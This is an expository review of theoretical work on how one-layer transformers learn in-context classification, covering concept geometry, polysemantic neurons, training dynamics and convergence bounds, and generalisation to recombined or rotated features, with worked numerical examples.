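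Grindrod compares three accounts of polysemy, in which a word has a list of separate senses, a core meaning that context modifies, or a region in a continuous space of meanings. He concludes that transformers combine the core meaning with the continuous space. Bu and colleagues' word model resembles an over-specified version of the core-meaning account, in which the core contains more than any one use needs and context selects from it. Grindrod leaves open whether the fixed vectors of real transformers work like this. The word model's dictionary of K features is also fixed, so it cannot represent the new senses that speakers can keep giving a word.

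### Polysemantic neurons

Interpretability researchers use the similar word "polysemantic" differently, to describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated features. A neuron here is one unit of a network, and its activity is a single entry in an internal vector. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), neurons in the first feed-forward layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic.

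Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on the choice of axes, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal and no information is lost.

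The same can happen in Bu and colleagues' model, which doesn't tie features to individual neurons (entries of the vector). If the feature directions don't line up with the axes, one neuron can respond to many of the 104 features, even if each word has only one. If each feature had its own axis, a word with three features would activate three neurons that each respond to one feature. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't show that tokens are polysemous in Bu and colleagues' sense.

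Polysemantic neurons can also result from superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* treats polysemanticity and superposition as related but distinct, and suggests that superposition may cause some of the polysemantic neurons found in practice.

Shi and colleagues illustrate superposition with two features, f₁ and f₂, that share one dimension. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the network stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. This is 1 if only the first feature is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if both or neither are. Because the features cancel when both are present, the scheme works well only if they rarely occur together. In the toy models that *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) discusses, feature directions spread apart, which reduces this interference. Bu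 and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming fewer features than dimensions.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Exact orthogonality is impossible once features outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for n directions of length one in m dimensions: at least one pair must have an inner product, ignoring its sign, of at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For Arora and colleagues' n = 2,000 basic vectors in m = 300 dimensions, this lower bound on the overlap is only about 0.05. But small overlaps add up. The sum of a direction's squared overlaps with all the others, averaged across directions, must be at least (n − m)/m, or about 5.7, compared with 1 for the direction's own squared length. Individual features would therefore be very hard to read from a word that had all 2,000. If a word had only four other features, with equal strength and random signs, the interference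 could be as low as about a tenth of the strength of the feature being read. Exact orthogonality is therefore a tolerable simplification if words have few features, but Bu and colleagues' proofs do not cover overlapping directions.

The restriction to two values per concept is more serious. Bu and colleagues give mammal, fish, bird and reptile as the values of an animal's category, but the two vectors a + b and a − b cannot represent four values. One could replace the category with yes-or-no concepts such as "mammal or not" and "bird or not", but these depend on one another, because a mammal cannot be a bird. The model draws a word's extra features without regard to such rules, so it could produce a word that is both a plant and a mammal.

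Hierarchies cause a similar problem. Bu and colleagues illustrate a and b with the vector for "bird", where the concept part is the step from plant to animal and the label part is the step from mammal to bird. But the step from plant to animal is also a contrast between two values, so in their notation it should be the label part of a broader concept. Their model doesn't allow a concept to apply only to words with a particular value of another concept, as "mammal or bird" applies only to animals.

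Finally, the transformer receives its word vectors ready-made. Training changes how it uses them but not M or Q, while a real language model learns its vectors and attention weights together. Some evidence suggests that this separation is reasonable. Nava and Wyart derive hierarchical geometry from word co-occurrence alone, without attention. Grindrod also cites an experiment by Suganami and Shinnou, who used word2vec vectors as a transformer's input vectors and found no loss of accuracy in classifying documents. But classifying documents is not in-context learning, so the result doesn't show that ready-made vectors would be enough for unseen tasks.

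The model also has no fixed vocabulary. Bu and colleagues sample every word anew, so a word like "dog" can't recur across prompts with the same vector. Their x may be closer to a vector partway through a language model, after earlier layers have added information from the context. The theory doesn't include those earlier layers, and Bu and colleagues suggest adding attention layers as one way to make it more realistic.

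## How training teaches attention to pick out the relevant concept

To answer a prompt correctly, Bu and colleagues' transformer has to find the demonstrations that have the same value of the shared concept as the query and use their labels, even when irrelevant features make other demonstrations more similar to the query. The paper's main theorem is about how quickly the transformer learns to do this during training.

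### A transformer with one layer

Each demonstration enters the transformer as one long vector, with the word vector x stacked on the label vector y. The query has zeros in place of a label:

(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (x_L, y_L), (x_query, 0)

In a standard transformer, the query, key and value matrices would act on the whole stacked vector. Bu and colleagues set most of their entries to zero, so that attention compares only words and passes on only labels. The score of demonstration l is

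s_l = (W_K x_l) · (W_Q x_query)

Softmax turns the L scores into weights, and attention outputs the average label ȳ, in which each y_l counts according to its weight. The feed-forward network then computes a single number:

f = r₁ ReLU(o₁ · ȳ) + … + r_m ReLU(o_m · ȳ)

Here m is the number of units, o_i is the weight vector of unit i, and r_i is a random sign that stays fixed. The transformer answers "positive" when f is positive. The query word affects f only through the attention weights.

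Training adjusts W_Q, W_K and the vectors o_i. The first two start as a small multiple of the identity matrix, so at first they only rescale a word vector, by 0.1 in the simulation. The o_i start as small random numbers. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of new prompts and adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. The loss for one prompt is the cross-entropy

log(1 + exp(−z))

where z is f multiplied by the correct answer, +1 or −1. The loss is 0.69 at z = 0, 0.13 at z = 2 and 2.13 at z = −2, so a larger output with the right sign always helps, but by less and less.

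Regularisation adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, which pulls the weights towards zero. The step size at step t is 2/(λ(γ + t)), so it shrinks as training goes on. The constant γ controls how soon the shrinking becomes noticeable. With the simulation's λ = 0.002 and γ = 10,000, the step size falls only from 0.1 to 0.099 over 100 steps.

### One prediction, step by step

Before training, both matrices multiply a word by 0.1, so a score is 0.01 times the inner product of two words. Without noise or irrelevant features, the inner products of 100 for a match and 50 for an opposite value therefore give scores of 1 and 0.5. If a prompt has two demonstrations of each kind, the matching pair receives

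2e¹ / (2e¹ + 2e^0.5) ≈ 0.62

or 62% of the weight.

Splitting the features into their concept part a and label part b shows where this preference comes from. The concept part adds 0.01 × ‖a‖² = 0.75 to every score. The label part adds 0.01 × ‖b‖² = 0.25 for a match and subtracts 0.25 for an opposite. Every term in the softmax therefore has the factor e^0.75, which cancels:

e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + e^−0.25) ≈ 0.62

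The concept part, a, marks what the prompt is about, but it doesn't affect which demonstrations attention selects, because a is the same in every word of the prompt and softmax depends only on differences between scores.

In terms of the labels' own concept part c and label part d, the average label for a positive query is

0.62(c + d) + 0.38(c − d) = c + 0.24d

and for a negative query it is c − 0.24d. The feed-forward network only has to read the sign in front of d. Two units are enough for this. Suppose that the first has r = +1 and inner products of 1 with c and 4 with d, and that the second has r = −1 and inner products of 1 and −4. For the positive query, their activities are 1.96 and 0.04, so f is 1.92. For the negative query the activities swap, and f is −1.92.

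The shared concept stands out in the average ȳ without the transformer explicitly identifying it, because every label contains a feature of that concept. A second concept that occurs in only one demonstration enters ȳ with only that demonstration's weight.

### What training changes in the attention layer

Putting 62% of the attention on matching demonstrations is enough for this simple prompt but not for harder ones. If one of the two opposite demonstrations shares an irrelevant feature with the query, its score rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and the matching pair's share drops to 47%. The average label then gives the wrong prediction. With one match and three opposites, the matching share is lower still. The following table gives the total weight on matching demonstrations when W_Q and W_K scale the direction b by larger factors and leave everything else at 0.1.

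| Scale along b | Two matches, two opposites | Same, but one opposite has an irrelevant feature in common with the query | One match, three opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (start) | 62% | 47% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 80% | 71% |
| 0.3 | 99% | 98% | 97% |

Small changes in scale have large effects because the scale enters the score twice, through W_Q and W_K, and softmax then exponentiates that score.

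Bu and colleagues prove that training does grow this direction. They first study the expected weights, meaning the weights averaged over the random choice of batches. By symmetry, the expected W_Q and W_K are equal at every step, and both can be written as

Σ α_k a_k a_kᵀ / ‖a_k‖⁴ + Σ β_k b_k b_kᵀ / ‖b_k‖⁴ + similar terms for all other directions

The matrix b bᵀ keeps only the component of a vector along b, so β_k measures how strongly the layer responds to the label part of concept k, and α_k does the same for the concept part. If two words share only concept k, their score is α²/‖a‖² + β²/‖b‖² when their values match and α²/‖a‖² − β²/‖b‖² when they don't. In the simulation, α starts at 7.5 and β at 2.5, which reproduces the contributions of 0.75 and 0.25.

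With this decomposition, one can follow a few coefficients instead of two matrices with a million entries each. At every step, regularisation multiplies α by (1 − step size × λ), and nothing pushes it up, because raising all the scores equally would not change the softmax. The coefficients of irrelevant features shrink at the same rate. A shared irrelevant feature is no evidence about the label, so its effects on the gradient cancel across prompts. Only β also has a growth term. It is proportional to

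β × (weight on positive demonstrations) × (weight on negative demonstrations)

The product of the two weights is 0.235 when they are 62% and 38%, and about 0.01 when they are 99% and 1%. Growth therefore slows once nearly all the attention is on one side. Because of the factor β, a coefficient that starts at exactly zero would never grow.

With the simulation's settings, this shrinkage reduces the irrelevant coefficients by only about 2% in 100 steps. So attention comes to ignore irrelevant features mostly because the label part outgrows them.

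### How the two layers learn together

The growth term for β has one more factor, which depends on the feed-forward network. Attending to the right labels lowers the loss only if the network maps those labels to the correct outputs. Its random initial weights may on balance map them to the opposite outputs, in which case β falls at first.

This early dip is temporary. In a balanced prompt, matching demonstrations have more than half of the attention weight from the start, so the average label leans towards the correct answer. Training therefore pushes each unit's response to d in the direction of its sign r_i. Bu and colleagues bound the number of steps before the network's overall response to labels is correct, and show that the expected weight on matching demonstrations stays above one half during those steps. After that, β only rises. Better attention makes the average label clearer, which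 helps the feed-forward network learn faster, and a better network makes β grow faster.

At first, some feed-forward units with the wrong sign respond to a given answer, but training weakens them or turns them off. In the useful units, the response to c ends up roughly equal to the response to d multiplied by the imbalance in attention. A unit with r = +1 is then active for positive queries and nearly inactive for negative ones, much like the two units with inner products of 1 and ±4.

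Growth stops when regularisation balances it. At that point α is at most on the order of its starting value, while β has reached a level that depends on λ only through the square root of a logarithm.

### How fast the error falls

The 0-1 error is the share of test prompts that the transformer answers wrongly. Bu and colleagues prove that, with high probability and after a threshold number of steps, the error after T steps is at most

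exp(−(γ + T) / S), where S = K₁ ‖q‖² ((L − 1)‖μ‖² + 1) / (C ν² m λ²)

K₁ is the number of task concepts, ‖μ‖ and ‖q‖ are the lengths of the word and label features, C is a constant not specified in the theorem, and ν is a safety margin explained in the proof. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of S log(1/ε) steps, so reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% takes as many extra steps as reducing it from 10% to 1%. If the error fell in proportion to 1/T, each tenfold reduction would multiply the total number of steps by ten. The threshold doesn't depend on ε, so it matters less as the target gets stricter.

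The first of the proof's two parts shows that the expected weights reach a state with no errors. Along the way, the useful feed-forward units have to overcome both the random initialization and the units that respond with the wrong sign, and the threshold is the time this takes.

The second part deals with the fact that a real training run uses one particular sequence of batches and so ends up somewhere near the expected weights, not exactly at them. If the distance is less than ν, the answers are still all correct. To bound the distance, imagine forecasting the final weights before training and revising the forecast after each batch. The revisions add up to the full deviation from the expected weights, and each revision is zero on average given what came before. A sequence with this property is called a martingale difference sequence, and large sums of such terms are very unlikely when every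 term is small:

probability of a deviation of at least ν ≤ 2 exp(−ν² / 2c²)

Here c² bounds the sum of the squared sizes of the revisions. If each of T batches can shift the final weights by an amount of order 1/T, then c² is of order 1/T, and the probability falls exponentially in T. Bu and colleagues credit this strategy to a 2019 paper on classification by Nitanda and Suzuki, two of their co-authors.

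The exponential rate applies only to the 0-1 error. This error depends only on the sign of f, so once the expected model classifies everything correctly by a clear margin, small fluctuations in the weights don't change the error. Those fluctuations still change the cross-entropy loss, which can fall much more slowly.

The theorem describes the shape of the curve but doesn't usefully predict training time. For the simulation's settings, ν is at most 0.019, so with C = 1 the formula gives an S of more than 800 billion steps, whereas the simulation ran for 100 steps.

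The formulas also imply that only part of the geometry of concepts makes learning efficient. Orthogonality between concepts helps by keeping their coefficients separate, but the positive inner product between a concept's two values makes learning harder, at least for prompts like those seen in training. As the two values become more similar, b gets shorter, ν gets smaller and the guaranteed rate gets worse. If the two word features in the simulation were orthogonal instead of having a cosine of 0.5, the matching pair in a balanced prompt would start with 73% of the weight instead of 62%.

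### The simulation

To check the theory, Bu and colleagues trained the transformer, which had 50 feed-forward units, on two task concepts with four demonstrations per prompt. Training lasted 100 epochs. Their algorithm counts each batch of 16 prompts as one epoch, so the run used about 1,600 prompts. They tested the model on 5,000 other prompts.

They tracked the training and test loss, the weight on matching demonstrations, and the largest coefficients in each group. They report fast convergence and coefficients that evolved as the theory predicts. This is good evidence for the mechanism because they measured the attention weights and coefficients directly instead of inferring them from accuracy.

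The simulation is weaker evidence for the theorem because it violates the theorem's conditions. For these settings, the conditions limit the standard deviation of the noise to 0.0001, but the simulation uses 0.01, which is a hundred times larger. The feed-forward weights also start more than 150 times larger than the conditions allow. The result may well hold beyond these conditions, but one run cannot show how far beyond.

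### Prompts without a match

The conditions set no minimum number of demonstrations, which Bu and colleagues present as an advantage. However, short prompts cause a problem that training cannot fix. If each demonstration gets its value by an independent coin flip, then in one of every 16 prompts with four demonstrations, all four have the opposite value to the query.

If all four demonstrations are negative, attention has only negative labels to average, so the average label is c − d whether the query is positive or negative. The feed-forward network receives the same input in both cases and gives the same answer, so it must be wrong in one of them. With four independent demonstrations, the error therefore cannot fall below 1/16, or about 6%.

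The proof avoids this limit because it averages over what the paper calls an "ideally-balanced prompt set", where half of the demonstrations match. Bu and colleagues explicitly require at least one match in their tests on shifted data. The convergence theorem needs the same restriction for its error to reach zero.

Training still helps considerably on the remaining prompts. A quarter of all prompts have exactly one match, and at the starting scale that match gets only 35% of the attention weight. If we ignore irrelevant features and assume that the feed-forward network reads signs correctly, the initial attention layer would be good enough for 11 out of every 16 prompts. Doubling the scale along b raises this to 15 out of 16, the most that any version of this transformer could achieve.

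### What the other assumptions cost

The most helpful assumption is that W_Q and W_K start as multiples of the identity matrix. The attention layer then compares each feature with itself and gives matches more weight even before training, so training only has to strengthen a comparison that is already correct. Language models normally start from random matrices, for which the proof's symmetry between W_Q and W_K would not hold.

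Part of the solution is also built into the architecture. Bu and colleagues set the other blocks of the matrices to zero, which fixes in advance that attention compares words and copies labels. In a language model, the example "Japan Tokyo" arrives as two separate tokens, and the model has to learn which is the input and which is the answer. Joining them would take at least one earlier attention layer, and this transformer has only one layer.

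Low noise matters for a different reason. The proof relies on a clear gap between the two classes to ensure that small fluctuations in the weights don't change any answer. If noise could turn a positive word into a negative one, some errors would remain however long training lasted, and the exponential bound could not hold. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, a 2025 follow-up by the same group, also proves that the 0-1 error converges, in a setting modelled on factual recall.

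### An earlier analysis with changing labels

Much of this design comes from *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024). That paper's transformer also has one layer, softmax attention, a ReLU network and stacked words and labels, and its query and key matrices also start with equal numbers along the diagonal. Each word is a relevant pattern plus a weaker irrelevant one. All patterns are orthogonal, which in Bu and colleagues' notation means that a and b have equal length.

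Li and colleagues find the same mechanism using a different model of the data. After training, almost all of the attention goes to demonstrations with the same relevant pattern as the query, and the feed-forward network separates the two labels. However, both analyses share a starting point, so neither tests whether a randomly initialised transformer would learn this mechanism.

The guarantees differ more. To reach an error of ε, Li and colleagues need a batch size of at least order 1/ε², so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many prompts. Bu and colleagues need only log(1/ε) steps with batches of any size. They describe this as an exponential improvement but acknowledge that the comparison is informal. One reason for caution is that Bu and colleagues bound the share of wrong answers, while Li and colleagues bound the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), which is harder because it is positive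 even for a correct answer if the output z is too small.

Li and colleagues also require a minimum prompt length, which grows as relevant demonstrations become rarer. Bu and colleagues call such lengths unrealistic. But a prompt has to be long enough to contain a relevant demonstration, and an analysis that drops the length condition still has to choose prompts that contain one.

In one respect, Li and colleagues' earlier model is closer to what people usually mean by in-context learning, because the transformer has to take the labelling from the demonstrations. In Bu and colleagues' model, the positive feature always has the same label. In Li and colleagues' model, each task uses two of the relevant patterns, one labelled +1 and the other −1, so a pattern can be positive in one prompt and negative in the next. Six patterns allow 30 such tasks. Li and colleagues prove that training on as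 few as six of them is enough for the other 24, provided that the training tasks give every pattern both labels equally often.

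## Why new combinations of known concepts can be solved, and when they cannot

After training, the attention layer in Bu and colleagues' transformer compares words mainly by their label parts, and the feed-forward network detects the sign of the label part in the average label. Neither layer depends on whether a label part appears with the same concept part as in training. The model should therefore be able to handle words that combine familiar parts in new ways. The paper's Proposition 1 formalizes this by proving how far test prompts can differ from training prompts while the share of wrong answers stays below a chosen level ε.

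### What Proposition 1 requires

The proposition holds for prompts of any length, including those with a single demonstration. All the words in a prompt must share at least one task concept, and at least one demonstration must have the same value of that concept as the query. Each word must also be equally likely to be positive or negative. If these conditions are met, concepts and irrelevant features can occur with any frequency.

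A new concept can also have new features, a* ± b* for words and c* ± d* for labels. The concept part a* must be a conic combination of the training concept parts, meaning a weighted sum with no negative weights, and b*, c* and d* must each be built the same way from the training parts of their own kind. With two training concepts, for example, b* can be 2b₁ + 0.5b₂ but not b₁ − b₂. b* must also be at least as long as a*, and d* at least as long as c*. Irrelevant features can be entirely new if they are orthogonal to the task features and of similar length.

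### The swap, step by step

In the recombination that Bu and colleagues simulated, the first concept's words change from a₁ ± b₁ to a₁ ± b₂, and the second concept's words from a₂ ± b₂ to a₂ ± b₁. Suppose that training has raised the scale of the attention matrices along both label parts from 0.1 to 0.3 and left everything else at 0.1. For the query a₁ + b₂, a demonstration with the same word then scores

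0.1² × ‖a₁‖² + 0.3² × ‖b₂‖² = 0.75 + 2.25 = 3

and a demonstration with the opposite word a₁ − b₂ scores 0.75 − 2.25 = −1.5. The familiar words a₁ ± b₁ produce exactly the same two scores, because b₁ and b₂ have equal lengths and training strengthens both directions equally. With two demonstrations of each kind, the matching pair receives 99% of the attention in either case. The trained matrices contain a separate term for each direction and no term that ties b₁ to a₁.

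A method that compared whole words with remembered training words could not choose a label for a₁ + b₂. The two most similar training words, a₁ + b₁ and a₁ − b₁, both have an inner product of 75 with it, but they have opposite labels.

The simulation swaps only the word features, so attention passes on the usual labels c₁ ± d₁ and the feed-forward network receives no new kind of input. Proposition 1 would also allow the labels to become c₁ ± d₂. In the earlier example, the positive unit has inner products of 1 with c and 4 with d, and the negative unit has 1 and −4. If these units respond in the same way to both concepts' labels, a positive query gives an average label of c₁ + 0.98d₂. The positive unit then outputs 1 + 4 × 0.98 = 4.92 and the negative unit outputs zero, so the answer is positive. Real training pushes the units towards this pattern.

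### The shifted tests

Besides the swap, Bu and colleagues tested the transformer on milder changes: prompts with five and with two demonstrations, and an 80/20 mix of the two concepts. For each test, they plotted the loss, the weight on matching demonstrations and the coefficients of the weight matrices. They concluded that the learned model is robust to these shifts.

Some of the tests are harder than others. If the 80% and 20% are shares of prompts, the error on the mixture is a weighted average of the errors on the two concepts, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. Prompt length has little effect when the prompt is balanced, because the attention on matches depends on the ratio of matching to opposite demonstrations. But the matching condition matters more in short prompts, since a quarter of random prompts with two demonstrations have no match, compared with one in 16 with four.

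Only the swap gives the transformer words of a new kind. With two task concepts, the swap is also the only new pairing available, so the experiment doesn't show how the transformer would perform with many concepts that had received unequal training.

### Prompts with few matches

Requiring one match is not enough by itself. Suppose that a prompt contains one matching demonstration and m opposite ones, and let g be the gap between their scores. The match receives a share of

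e^g / (e^g + m)

of the attention. This is more than half only if g is greater than log m. If it is less than half, the average label leans towards the wrong answer. The following table applies this rule to the simulated word features at several scales along b.

| Scale along b | Score gap g | Most opposite demonstrations that one match can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (start) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 7 |
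| 0.3 | 4.5 | 90 |

Every trained model has such a limit. At a scale of 0.3, the model still gives the wrong answer to a prompt with a shared concept, one match and 99 opposites. More training or weaker regularisation raises the limit without removing it. In the theory, the final gap grows only with the logarithm of 1/λ, where λ is the strength of regularisation.

Such prompts are rare because positive and negative words must be equally likely. Among 100 demonstrations with values set by coin flips, about 50 will match, and the chance of exactly one match is negligible. Medium-length prompts are slightly riskier for a weakly trained model. At a scale of 0.2, a prompt with nine demonstrations fails if only one matches, which happens in about 1.8% of nine-demonstration prompts with at least one match. Someone choosing demonstrations by hand could easily produce a skewed prompt, which the proposition's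 guarantee does not cover.

The proof has the same limitation. Its bound on the attention weight assigns L*/2 demonstrations to each value, where L* is the test length, and the two factors then cancel. The accompanying text says that a very small share of matches would also be enough, but the displayed bound does not establish this. According to a footnote to the proposition, a stricter length requirement could replace the balance condition. The log m rule suggests that this is because limiting the length also limits m.

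Choosing any frequency for irrelevant features also requires a condition. In the simulation, each irrelevant feature that a demonstration shares with the query adds 1 to the demonstration's score, because training leaves those directions near their starting scale. An opposite demonstration sharing five such features would overcome a gap of 4.5. In the proof's worst case, all 103 other features could favour the wrong demonstration.

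Bu and colleagues deal with this by requiring a small starting scale for the attention matrices. For the simulation's settings, that limit is about 0.034 under the most generous choice of an unspecified constant, but the simulation starts at 0.1. Its success therefore depends on words having about one irrelevant feature each, and it doesn't test the arbitrary frequencies that the proposition allows.

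### Negative weights and a common polarity

The rule against negative weights is essential for labels. If a new concept's positive label is c₁ − d₁, then d* = −d₁. Attention still selects the right demonstrations, but the two example units now produce −4.92 for a positive query. Mixed signs, as in d* = d₁ − d₂, can also make the result zero, because the responses to d₁ and d₂ cancel and both units output 1.

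A negative weight on a word concept does not by itself cause failure. If b* = −b₁ and the labels stay the same, the positive word is a₁ − b₁. This word still matches other copies of itself, and attention copies their positive label. The transformer can also follow demonstrations that consistently pair old words with the opposite old labels, because it takes its answer from the labels in the demonstrations. But it cannot learn from a prompt that a label direction should produce the opposite output.

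The conic condition requires every feature that contributes to a positive word or label to have been positive in training. In the proof, this rules out what Bu and colleagues call "self-conflict". It also means that the proof covers prompts with several shared concepts only when the concepts' values agree. Suppose that every word has both a sentiment and a level of formality, and that the query has positive sentiment but is informal. If "formal" is the positive value of formality, the matching labels contain d₁ and −d₂, which pull the single output in opposite directions.

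The new tasks are new only in a limited sense, because all the concepts share one positive-negative polarity and a recombined task uses the same polarity as the old ones. The group's follow-up, *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, acknowledges this limit, describing the 2024 paper as assuming that new label features share a consistent signal, such as +1 or −1. The follow-up's own theorem requires only the concept parts to be conic combinations, and the label parts can be new.

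The proposition therefore shows that a learned comparison still works when its parts appear in new combinations. This is a real form of generalisation, because a lookup of whole words would fail on those combinations.

A linguistic example of the swap is also hard to find. A word a₁ + b₂ would be marked as having a sentiment, but its value would lie along the direction from informal to formal. The prompt about Newton and Edison instead combines two whole concepts, inventors and invented stories, without swapping any contrast between them. Bu and colleagues nevertheless title the formal version of this result "Innovation" and suggest that it may help explain how language models design algorithms when an evolutionary search repeatedly selects and refines their proposals. The theorem concerns the sign of one number, so it offers little support for that suggestion.

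### A length condition that excludes the simulated swap

The condition requires b* to be at least as long as a*, but in the training words a is longer than b (8.66 versus 5 in the simulation). The swapped words reuse these parts at the same lengths, so they violate the condition, as would the original training words.

The formal version in the appendix keeps the condition, so Proposition 1 as stated does not cover the swap that Bu and colleagues present as confirming it. It would cover a stretched version, such as a₁ ± 2b₂, whose label part has length 10.

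The condition is probably stronger than necessary. Since the concept part cancels in the softmax, its length relative to b* should not affect attention. But b* must not be too short, because halving it cuts the score gap from 4.5 to about 1.1, and one match can then outweigh only three opposites instead of 90. If so, the successful swap is evidence for a broader result than the paper's.

The appendix also narrows the result by requiring all the new word parts to be orthogonal to one another, and all the new label parts as well. Two sums of orthogonal vectors with no negative weights can be orthogonal only if they have no vector in common. Since the formal version builds as many new concepts as there were old ones, and none of the new parts can be zero, each new part must be a single old part, possibly rescaled.

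With two concepts, for example, choosing b₁* = b₁ + b₂ would leave no valid choice for b₂*. The formal version therefore allows old parts to be paired differently and rescaled, but not blended. Blending would be possible if the test used fewer concepts than the training.

### Input features outside the learned directions

Every label part in Proposition 1 lies in directions that training has strengthened. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where the directions themselves change, using a one-layer softmax transformer with no feed-forward network on a regression task. Each input x is one of K orthogonal, unit-length features v₁, …, v_K. The answer is w · x, where w is a random vector that stays fixed within a prompt. To answer a query, the transformer has to find the demonstrations with the same feature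 and copy their answer.

The test inputs come from another set of K orthogonal features, u₁, …, u_K, while w has the same distribution as before. Under the earlier classification, this is a change in the inputs but not in the family of tasks.

The score between two features is the product of the first feature, a learned matrix and the second feature. Deng and colleagues call it α if the two features are the same and β if they differ. So α measures how strongly attention responds to the correct feature, and β measures interference from an incorrect one. If every feature is equally common in the prompt, the attention on the correct feature is

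p = e^α / (e^α + the sum of e^β over the other features)

The error follows directly. Because w is random and the features are orthogonal, the answers for different features are independent and have variance one. If the other features receive weights q_n, the expected squared error is

(1 − p)² + the sum of the q_n²

The theorem multiplies this by 1/(2K), because the loss includes a factor of one half and each feature is the query with probability 1/K.

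What remains is to find α and β for test features. Let P(u) be the part of u that lies in the subspace of the training features, and let v̄ be the sum of the training features divided by √K, which gives it length one. Deng and colleagues show that, up to a common positive factor,

α for u_k = ‖P(u_k)‖² − (u_k · v̄)²

β between u_n and u_k = P(u_n) · P(u_k) − (u_n · v̄)(u_k · v̄)

Attention thus ignores everything outside the training subspace, and also the direction of the average v̄ within it. Every training feature has the same inner product with v̄, so this component does not help tell the features apart. Attention ignores the concept part in Bu and colleagues' model for the same reason.

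These formulas predict two kinds of complete failure. If all the test features are orthogonal to the training subspace, α and β are zero for every query, and attention spreads evenly over the K features. If the training and test subspaces are the same but one test feature equals v̄, attention spreads evenly for that query. Deng and colleagues compare this with random guessing, but the transformer returns the average of the answers in the prompt. For K = 4, this gives an expected squared error of 0.75, compared with 1 for always answering zero.

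The identity initialisation in Bu and colleagues' model would make the first kind of failure less severe. Directions that training doesn't affect keep a scale close to 0.1, so if a label part lay in a completely new direction, about 62% of the attention would still go to the matches in a balanced prompt. This effect comes from the starting weights, and long training with regularisation would gradually remove it.

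### Why failure inside the training subspace is compatible with Proposition 1

The second kind of failure does not contradict Proposition 1, even though v̄ is a sum of training features with positive weights. When K = 2, the average v̄ points along v₁ + v₂, which is the concept part of the pair, and v₁ − v₂ gives the direction of the label part. A query equal to v̄ has a concept part but no label part, so there is nothing for attention to match. Proposition 1 excludes such words by requiring b* to be at least as long as a*.

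The effect appears gradually as both features are rotated within their plane. The following table lists the attention after each rotation, calculated with the formulas above, for a model whose training has brought attention on the correct feature to 90%.

| Rotation | Correct attention for u₁ | Correct attention for u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90% | 90% |
| 20° | 77% | 93% |
| 45° | 50% | 90% |
| 60° | 40% | 82% |
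| 90° | 50% | 50% |

At 45°, u₁ equals v̄. At 60°, attention gives more weight to the wrong feature, because u₁ and u₂ lie on the same side of the label direction and u₂ lies further along it. That cannot happen in Bu and colleagues' setting, where the two values of a concept are always a* + b* and a* − b*, on opposite sides at equal distances. A general rotation can destroy the contrast that attention has learned even if it stays within the subspace, but their conditions preserve that contrast.

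### Experiments with rotated features and natural text

Deng and colleagues rotated the training features in a simulation with four features in eight dimensions, and the measured error agreed with their formula. A small multi-layer transformer showed two error patterns depending on the direction of the rotation, both consistent with the theory.

They then tested BERT on a dataset of sentence pairs that either are or aren't paraphrases. Before the last layer, they rotated 256 of the model's 768 dimensions, choosing those where the classifier's weights for its two answers differed either most or least. The two choices again produced distinct patterns, which matched those of the small transformer. This supports the view that the direction of a shift matters as well as its size.

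To test a more natural shift, they trained BERT on the fiction part of MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They tested it on four other genres and on SNLI, a similar dataset that they treated as further from the training data. Within each source, they grouped examples by cosine similarity to the average fiction example. The error rose with distance for government, telephone and *Slate* magazine texts, but stayed within a narrow range for travel. On SNLI, it fell, rose and fell again, which resembles the simulated curve at large rotations.

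These results are suggestive at best. BERT classifies sentence pairs here without learning a task from demonstrations, so the experiments don't test in-context learning directly. The distance measure also fits the theory poorly, because it counts examples near the training average as the least shifted, while the theory predicts that a query equal to the average is one of the hardest. The two averages aren't directly comparable, since real sentence vectors are not a small set of orthogonal features, but that also makes a resemblance between curves harder to interpret.

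### Fine-tuning on the new features

If the prompt alone is not enough, further training on the new features can correct the attention weights. This is no longer in-context learning, and it may worsen performance on the old features. Deng and colleagues measure this forgetting as the increase in error on the old features, so a negative value means that performance on them has improved.

Their analysis assumes that each new feature u_k overlaps only with the old feature v_k that it replaces, with cosine γ_k. During fine-tuning, α for each new feature rises, and the corresponding β weights fall by the same total amount. The effect on the old features depends on the cosines:

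- α for v_k rises by γ_k² times the increase for u_k.
- β between v_n and v_k falls by γ_n γ_k times the decrease between u_n and u_k.

Since γ_k² is never negative, fine-tuning does not weaken the response to a correct old feature. Interference falls if the two cosines have the same sign and rises if they have opposite signs. In a simulation with two features, the researchers kept one feature unchanged and varied the other's cosine from −1 to 1. Performance on the old features got worse when that cosine was close to −1, but improved when it was slightly negative or positive.

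BERT behaved similarly when Deng and colleagues rotated 384 randomly chosen dimensions and fine-tuned only the last layer. Over ten runs, average forgetting was clearly positive near a rotation of 180 degrees and lowest around 90 degrees. On natural text, forgetting generally increased with distance from the fiction examples, though travel was again an exception. The researchers suggest choosing or weighting fine-tuning examples by their similarity to the original data.

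### Adding up tasks in regression

The results so far concern new words or inputs. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, apply a similar idea to the task vector w in linear regression. They study how linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, behaves when the training tasks occupy only part of the space.

One model trains on tasks from a single subspace of dimension r. Another trains on two such subspaces at right angles, with each prompt using a task from only one of them. The test tasks lie in a subspace at an angle θ between the two. In the simplest case, one training subspace contains tasks that point east or west, the other contains tasks that point north or south, and the test task points north-east. This task has zero probability in training, but it is the sum of an eastern part and a northern part.

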